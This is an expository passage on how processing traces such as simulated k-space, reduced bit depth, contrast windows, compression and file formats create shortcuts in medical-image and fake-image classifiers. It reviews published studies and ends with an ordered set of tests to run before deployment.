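Researchers still simulate k-space from finished images. IXI, a collection of brain scans, contains no raw measurements, so *Continuous K-space Recovery Network with Image Guidance for Fast MRI Reconstruction* (2024) simulates them by applying a Fourier transform to the images. *PAS-Mamba* (2026) also uses IXI. *Mamba-Based Modality Disentanglement Network for Multi-Contrast MRI Reconstruction* (2025) simulates measurements from IXI and from BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans, then removes points using a variable-density sampling pattern. If the original images were zero-padded and the pattern keeps more points near the centre of k-space, as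 such patterns usually do, the simulation meets the conditions Shimron and colleagues warned about.

All three papers also use at least one dataset of real measurements, which makes their results easier to check. *Optimized Multi-Contrast Self-Supervised MRI Reconstruction using Learned k-space Partitioning* (2026) does the same, and explains that it simulates data because no public raw dataset combines several types of image from a scanner with a strong magnetic field. It makes the simulated data more realistic by adding artificial phase and the effects of ten receiver coils. These examples show that the practice continues, but they don't show how common it is.

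Such additions can't restore what earlier processing removed. In *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain that zero-padding can be undone by cropping k-space, but only if the data haven't been processed further. Combining the coils and compressing the image are irreversible. They therefore recommend training on raw data where possible, and always testing on it.

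More raw data are becoming available. *CMRxRecon* provides 300 sets of heart measurements with a description of their processing, and *MosaicMRI* (2026) adds raw scans of muscles, bones and joints. The *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook* lists nine steps between raw measurements and a published image and advises researchers to release the code for all of them.

Shang and colleagues show that simulated training data can work well if the simulation imitates the scanner. They turned ordinary photographs into 1.1 million training examples, varying the noise and simulating a new random arrangement of receiver coils for each. A network trained only on these examples reconstructed real scans better than all the competing methods on every dataset except fastMRI's brain scans, which the competing neural networks had trained on. The tests used real measurements from several coils, so the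 network could not benefit from the processing of finished images. However, they deleted data points after the scan, so values calculated by parallel imaging could still affect the result if any of the datasets contained them.

### Fewer shades of grey in X-rays

Preparing chest X-rays for a public dataset can remove information that a classifier needs. X-ray machines commonly record 12-bit images, which have 4,096 shades of grey, but many public datasets store only 8-bit images, which have 256. If software compresses the whole range evenly, each group of 16 neighbouring shades becomes a single shade.

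Radiologists keep the full range of values but view part of it at a time, through a contrast window with centre c and width w. Values below c − w/2 become black, values above c + w/2 become white, and those in between spread over the screen's full range. With a centre of 2,500 and a width of 3,000, the window runs from 1,000 to 4,000. A raw value of 2,000 then becomes 85 on a scale of 0 to 255, whereas it would be about 125 without the window. If a hospital changed the window, the classifier's input would therefore change even if the X-ray stayed the same.

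Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *WindowNet*, compared several ways of preparing X-rays for a classifier of 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Each network was trained and tested on images prepared in the same way, so the experiment measured the value of the information rather than the cost of a mismatch. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the findings (0.5 is no better than guessing):

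| Input and network | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 8-bit images | 0.759 |
| 12-bit images | 0.772 |
| 12-bit images, best single window | 0.775 |
| 12-bit images, extra layer without windows | 0.790 |
| The same, with random brightness and contrast in training | 0.804 |
| 12-bit images, 14 windows adjusted during training | 0.812 |

Windows account for only part of the rise from 0.759 to 0.812 that Wollek and colleagues emphasize. The extra grey values added 0.013, and a network with a similar extra layer but no windows reached 0.790. Random changes in brightness and contrast then gave almost two thirds of the further gain from windows. A single window hardly helped on average, probably because different findings are easiest to see in different ranges.

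The margins of error for fractures are also more than twice as wide for the last three networks as for the first two. This suggests the researchers used different test images for the two groups, so comparisons within each group are more reliable than comparisons between the groups.

### Processing and the prediction of race

Image preparation may also affect whether a classifier can use a patient's race as a shortcut. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from datasets not used in training, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists generally can't tell race from an X-ray. The networks still did better than chance when the images had only 4 by 4 pixels. Training on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital made little difference, so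 differences between machines or hospitals probably don't fully explain the result.

A 2024 study by Lotter found that technical settings influence how networks recognize race in chest X-rays, and that reducing this influence also reduces bias in missed diagnoses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites the study as evidence that the direction from which the X-ray was taken is a major factor. It also cites research that identified race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. A contrast window changes those numbers, so it could become a processing trace if hospitals used different windows for different groups of patients.

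Sutariya and Petersen tested three ways of removing information about race from the input. One blacked out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them, the reverse of the blacked-out-lung test for COVID-19 classifiers. Another cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and the third evened out the contrast in small regions. They trained networks to detect disease in X-rays from one dataset, MIMIC, then trained a small classifier to predict race from the networks' features. These are the AUCs on X-rays from another dataset, CheXpert:

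| Preparation | Predicting race | Detecting disease |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out the surroundings | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Evening out the contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Cropping made race harder to predict and barely affected how well disease could be predicted, whereas blacking out the surroundings made both harder to predict. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the risk of a racial shortcut. But on new images from MIMIC, race was as easy to predict with cropping (0.641) as without it (0.639). The small race classifier was trained only on MIMIC, so cropping may have made it transfer less well to CheXpert without removing the information about race from the features.

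A network's features can also contain information about race without the network using it to detect disease. A more direct measure is how much the accuracy of disease detection differs between racial groups. On CheXpert, cropping reduced the average difference in AUC from 0.078 to 0.068, but on MIMIC the difference rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035.

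## How to test whether a classifier tracks its target

A classifier tracks its target if its output changes when the target changes and stays the same when only the processing changes. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to establish either, because in many test sets the target and the processing change together. A test for tracking should compare the classifier's outputs on inputs that differ in the target but were processed the same way, and on inputs that show the same thing but were processed differently.

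### Four groups of images instead of two

Suppose a detector gives each image a score from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The team's test set contains generated PNG files and real JPEG files. To separate the two influences, the team adds the missing groups. It saves the generated images as JPEGs, and it finds photographs that nobody has ever compressed, since converting a JPEG to PNG would keep the traces. The table gives invented average scores:

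| | PNG | JPEG | Change due to compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.98 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Real | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| Difference due to the target | 0.38 | 0.33 | |

The target effect is the average of 0.38 and 0.33, or 0.355. The processing effect is the average of 0.63 and 0.58, or 0.605, so this detector responds more to compression than to whether the image is generated.

The original test set compares only generated PNGs with real JPEGs, which gives a gap of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. This gap is the sum of the target effect (0.355) and the compression effect (0.605), because the images differ in both respects. A team that saw only this comparison would credit the whole gap to the target, although 63% of it comes from compression. If deployment reversed the formats, the compression effect would be subtracted from the target effect instead. Generated JPEGs would then score 0.25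 lower than real PNGs, and the detector would rate the fakes as more real than the photographs.

The detector responds to its target, since generated images score higher than real ones within each format, though it also responds to the processing. If the team compressed every image before scoring it and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.2, the detector might work, depending on how widely the scores vary around their averages.

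A classifier's output should stay the same only under processing that leaves enough evidence to determine the right answer. JPEG compression at quality 1, for example, destroys most of the evidence in a picture, so the score should become less certain.

### When a processing trace counts as evidence

A classifier can be accurate without tracking its target. If every fake in deployment were a PNG and every photograph a JPEG, a detector that read only the file format would always be right. The format would not be a shortcut, because it would predict the label as reliably in deployment as in training. This is a serious objection to the idea that classifiers should ignore traces. Scientists often use side effects as evidence. Weather radar, for example, measures how fast rain is moving from the change in frequency of the reflected signal, the same effect that makes a train's horn drop in pitch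 as the train passes.

That works because physicists know what causes the change in pitch. Similarly, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that the understanding neural networks provide in science is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by our inability to follow their calculations.

Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognizes skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer. Another predicts diseases from hospital records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.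 The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much such networks explain and misidentifies what is uncertain. The networks are based on data, so they do capture real dependencies, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind those dependencies.

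Both philosophers are concerned with scientific understanding, while a company may only want correct answers. But in practice, both views recommend finding out what produces a processing trace. A team that knows the mechanism can predict when the trace will disappear. Resizing or compression may remove a decoder's trace, and a file format lasts only until somebody saves the file again.

A team can reasonably rely on a trace if it knows what causes it and has checked that the trace survives the whole path to the model. If anyone has a motive to fool the classifier, the trace must also be hard to add or remove, which rules out file formats and the length of a silence.

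### Predicting the label without the evidence

The easiest test is to train a simple model, separate from the classifier, to predict each file's label from its format, width, height, compression table, duration, recording device and anything else known about it except its content. Image width was enough to predict the label in the Chameleon benchmark, and the length of the opening silence was a good predictor of fake speech.

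A good score on this test means the data contain a possible shortcut, but the classifier may not use it. A poor score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a file's properties may not show how it was processed earlier.

Another approach is to hide the target and train on what remains. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this early in the pandemic in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. Several teams had trained networks to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and reported accuracies between 92% and 98%. Most papers took their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could get the diagnosis right by recognizing an X-ray's source.

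Maguolo and Nanni resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and painted a black square over the middle. The largest square they used was 300 pixels wide and hid 69% of a square image, including most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to name the source of each image. The four possible sources were the COVID-19 repository (144 suitable images), the large NIH and CheXpert collections, and a set of children's X-rays. They split the COVID-19 images into 11 parts and tested each part with a network trained on the other 10. As far as the records allowed, they kept images uploaded by the same doctor together, so that the network could not rely on recognizing a hospital it had seen in training.

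If the images differed only in the lungs, the AUC would be close to 0.5. These are the results for telling the COVID-19 repository from each of the others:

| Compared with | 300-pixel square | 240-pixel square, contrast evened out and edges cropped |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| Children's X-rays | 0.993 | 0.974 |

For comparison, Maguolo and Nanni mention a well-known network that detected pneumonia from complete X-rays with an AUC of 0.76. The last column shows the results of testing whether the network was using contrast or image shape, both of which differed visibly between the collections. Reducing those differences helped little, so the network must have been using other cues.

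The AUC overstates how easily the network recognized the repository. With the 300-pixel square, the network classified only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images correctly by source. The AUC was high mainly because the network rarely assigned other X-rays to the repository.

The experiment shows that a classifier could get excellent scores in the usual kind of test from images with almost no evidence of disease. It does not show that the published classifiers worked this way, because Maguolo and Nanni trained new networks on images with most of the lungs hidden. A network trained on whole images may use the lungs. Hiding the middle of an image also hides any marks of its source there, so the sources are at least as recognizable as the test suggests. One team avoided the problem by collecting its own X-rays of both COVID-19 patients and healthy people, and its classifier's AUC was only 0.80.

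A common remedy is to test the network on a collection it was not trained on. Maguolo and Nanni tried this with the middle still blacked out, so the AUC should again have been about 0.5. It was 0.68 when they left NIH out of the training data and 0.62 when they left out CheXpert. When they left out the children's X-rays, it was 0.36, so the network usually rated those X-rays as more likely to be COVID-19 than the COVID-19 images. It had probably learned what the two other collections looked like and assigned anything unfamiliar to COVID-19. An outside test set can remove one difference between sources and introduce another.

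Hiding the target also works on an already-trained network, as in the experiment with meaningless textures of different sizes. This tests the actual classifier, but the inputs are so unlike its training data that its outputs may not reflect how it classifies ordinary inputs.

### Changing one processing step

A more direct test is to take an image, change only its processing, and see how far the score moves. Ricker and colleagues built BIAS-ID around this measurement. If C(x) is the detector's score for image x, and T is a processing step such as compression at a certain quality, the score shift is

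Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

Ricker and colleagues average the shift in the detector's score for real images and for generated images, then add the two averages. If the processing step doesn't affect the detector, both averages are near zero. If the step destroys evidence, they expect real images to score higher and generated ones lower. Both then move towards 0.5, and the averages cancel. If the detector associates the step with one class, the averages don't cancel. In the invented example, compression shifts real images by −0.58 and generated ones by −0.63. The sum is −1.21, which is twice the processing effect.

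The overall sensitivity across a range of settings, such as JPEG qualities from 100 to 10, is the average of the absolute values of the sums at each setting. It lies between 0 and 2.

Ricker and colleagues tested published detectors on an extended version of Synthbuster and on the 1,000 uncompressed photographs behind it, reduced to a size closer to that of the fakes. DRCT had paired training like B-Free's, but its fakes were photographs that a diffusion model had reconstructed. RINE reads the intermediate layers of the encoder CLIP, and SPAI looks for unusual frequency patterns. AIDE, which also uses frequency patterns, is included for comparison. The table shows the effect of JPEG compression:

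| Detector | Average shift, real | Average shift, generated | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

B-Free was the least sensitive, which suggests that its paired training worked for this kind of processing. RINE's two shifts cancel almost exactly, but its overall sensitivity is 0.150, so its scores must have moved towards "generated" at some quality levels and towards "real" at others, which an average over all quality levels would hide.

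Ricker and colleagues describe both SPAI and AIDE as shifting towards "real" under compression, but their results clearly support this only for AIDE. SPAI's scores for real photographs rose slightly on average, so a large part of SPAI's response to compression seems to be a loss of evidence.

A detector may be robust to one kind of processing but not to another. WebP compression changed the scores of DRCT, RINE and SPAI more than JPEG did, and it pushed DRCT's scores towards "generated". Ricker and colleagues suspect that the detectors' training data contained no WebP files. Enlarging images raised the scores of DRCT and SPAI. Shrinking them lowered SPAI's scores but left those of RINE and DRCT fairly stable. Converting the images to greyscale lowered the average score for generated images from 0.87 to almost zero for SPAI and from 0.76 to 0.42 for RINE, but B-Free could still separate the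 classes almost perfectly.

B-Free's weakness was with shrunken images. When the researchers halved the width and height with bicubic interpolation, its average score for generated images fell from 0.93 to 0.62, while its score for photographs rose only from 0.02 to 0.05. BIAS-ID counts this as a bias towards "real" because the two shifts don't cancel out.

Another possible explanation is that the detector looks for a generator's traces and labels an image "real" whenever it finds none. If shrinking destroys those traces, the scores of generated images fall and those of photographs stay near zero, as B-Free's did. The assumption that lost evidence moves both classes towards 0.5 doesn't hold for such a detector. The shift for real photographs is therefore often more informative than the shift for generated images. AIDE's drop of 0.547 on photographs must be a response to compression itself,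 as with the uncompressed portraits from FFHQ.

The measurement needs little data. With 50 photographs and 50 images per generator, the overall sensitivity to JPEG was within 0.06 of the final figure for every detector. But the measurement covers only steps that someone thinks of and can apply with software, and BIAS-ID applies them one at a time. The measurement can't test for a difference in content, such as one class containing more landscapes.

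The test results also depend on the starting images. When Ricker and colleagues used the photographs at their original size, DRCT and RINE gave them higher scores and made more errors. If the photographs had already been through JPEG compression, the test would measure the effect of a second compression.

### Matching the test set

A team that suspects a classifier relies on a particular cue can build a test set in which that cue no longer separates the classes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) did this with chest drains, tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and that are visible on X-rays. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" come from patients who already have a drain, so a network can learn to detect the tube. It may then miss the patients who still need treatment.

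Two data science students marked the drains in X-rays from CheXpert, and a radiologist supplied the same information for NIH. The researchers trained networks on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested them on 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 without, varying only how many of the collapsed lungs had drains. None of the other X-rays had one:

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH |
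|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

On the matched test set (the last row), the networks still did much better than chance, so they had learned something besides the drain. More training data did not remove their dependence on the drain. On CheXpert, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised the AUC in every row, but the difference between the first and last rows shrank only from 0.104 to 0.080.

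This experiment lacks one of the four possible groups: X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung. High scores for that group would be strong evidence that the drain itself triggers the diagnosis. Without it, part of the difference could have another cause. For example, patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

Selecting or altering inputs can change more than the cue. A team that crops or compresses files to make the classes match should also run a processing-only control, as Pandey did with Chameleon.

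### Retraining without the cue

Retraining instead tests whether the data contain other evidence that a network could use. The data contained plenty for image detectors trained without format and size cues, but much less for speech detectors trained without silences.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images where fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics. They rewrote each image as a sum of cosine patterns, removed some of the coarsest, which mostly carry shading and camera effects, and trained new networks on images rebuilt from the rest. Removing these patterns from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The original networks had relied on the coarse patterns even though the fine ones were more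 informative. Reducing the resolution of the images increased this reliance, so resizing can encourage a shortcut as well as leave traces of its own.

A higher score after retraining is not always a good sign. One of their datasets is a sample of GenImage. If the sample kept GenImage's file formats, removing the coarse patterns could have led the network to rely more on compression, which shows up in the fine patterns. The score would then have risen because the network replaced one shortcut with a more predictive one.

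A retrained network also can't show how the original one made its decisions. And removing a cue requires knowing what it is. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) argues that this is often unrealistic in medicine. Hospitals record different information about their images, and there are many possible shortcuts, which are related to one another. Covering random parts of the image during training doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide a small sign of disease.

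Boland and colleagues instead train one network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. A second network learns from the full dataset but also has to imitate the first one's predictions, including those made from its intermediate layers. In many of their experiments, the second network did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. This avoids labelling the shortcut in every image, but somebody still has to choose a small set without it.

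### Why attribution maps can miss the cue

An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a classifier's output. Such maps seem to let a tester find shortcuts without suspecting a particular one in advance. In the best-known example, from 2019, a map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be linked to one class.

*Feature salience* (2026) questions the lesson people drew from this, arguing that the maps respond to how much a feature stands out in the image rather than how informative it is about the label. If so, a map might highlight a watermark even if the watermark were equally common in both classes. The researchers in 2019 established the link to the label separately, by examining the data.

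*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation on networks deliberately trained to use a shortcut. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for. Invisible shortcuts, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find. The maps also pointed to shortcuts in networks that did not use them.

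This is a problem for anyone looking for processing traces. A map shows where in the image the influence lies, which helps with a watermark or a chest drain. But the JPEG grid and the blur from resizing cover the whole picture, so a map of a detector that relies on them may highlight faces and edges and look sensible. The finding also weakens one step in Sullivan's argument, the use of such maps to rule out networks that rely on proxies, such as the snow behind a wolf.

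*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. It judges explanations by whether they differ between networks trained with and without the shortcut, but a team that doesn't know the shortcut usually has no network trained without it to compare with.

Other researchers combine the maps to get more information from them. A shortcut may be rare or appear in different places, and even if a network always uses it, some maps may not show this. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore summarizes maps over a whole dataset. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between networks. Both methods should help most with cues that occupy a definite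 part of the image.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method for classifiers that receive an image and a text together. The method measures how much of each decision depends on the image and how much on the text, and flags unusual proportions. In tests with planted shortcuts, it caught every case in the images and 73.8% of those in the texts, without false alarms. But the tests began with only 10 or 15 inputs per group. The method also needs two kinds of input to compare, so it could not find a compression shortcut in a detector that receives only images.

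Attribution maps can still suggest a cue to investigate. An unremarkable map is no reason to skip the other tests.

### Sending inputs through the deployed system

The tests so far use files the team prepared itself. In deployment, an image may pass through a phone, a messaging service, a website and a resizing library before it reaches the model. Testing each step separately can miss their combined effect, which depends on their order. For example, if a service compresses an image as a JPEG and then shrinks it to three quarters of its width, the 8-pixel blocks left by compression become 6 pixels wide, but they stay 8 pixels wide if it shrinks the image first.

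The team can check the whole path by sending raw inputs through the deployed system, saving the numbers that reach the model, and comparing them with what the training code produces from the same inputs. This requires no labels, and it would have exposed the squashed ultrasound images at once. Small differences in pixel values may be harmless, so the team should also compare the model's outputs for both versions.

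If the numbers agree, there is no mismatch for those inputs, but the classifier may still use a shortcut. Testing for one requires inputs with known labels. If a team uploads 20 known fakes to its website and the detector misses them all, the team can be 95% confident that the detector catches fewer than 14% of such fakes, however well it did on the held-out test set.

### An order of tests before deployment

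Someone about to deploy a classifier can run the cheap tests on any model and save the expensive ones for cues that have already aroused suspicion:

1. Try to predict the label from file properties alone. This takes an afternoon at most. If it works, list the properties that made it possible, since they are the first candidates for the later tests.
2. Send a few dozen raw inputs through the deployed system and compare what reaches the model with what the training code produces. Fix any mismatch before going on, because it would distort all later results.
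3. Change one processing step at a time on about 50 inputs per class, and record how far the scores move and in which direction. Include every step found in the deployment path and every property from the first test that software can change.
4. For each step that moves the scores, fill in all four groups of the two-by-two table. If the processing effect is as large as the target effect, the ordinary test score says little about deployment.
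5. Build a matched test set for the cues that remain, with a processing-only control if matching alters the files. This can take weeks if people have to label the cue by hand, as with the chest drains.
6. Train a new network on inputs with the target hidden. This is worth the cost when the classes come from different sources and nobody knows how the sources differ.
7. Retrain without the cue, and repeat the third and fourth tests on the new network in case it has found another shortcut.
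8. Run the classifier on real inputs without acting on its output, and have people label a random sample. For rare targets, add known examples, because a random sample may contain none.

A team that can run only two of these tests should choose the second and third. Both test the actual classifier without retraining it, and together they check how inputs reach the model and how it responds to them.
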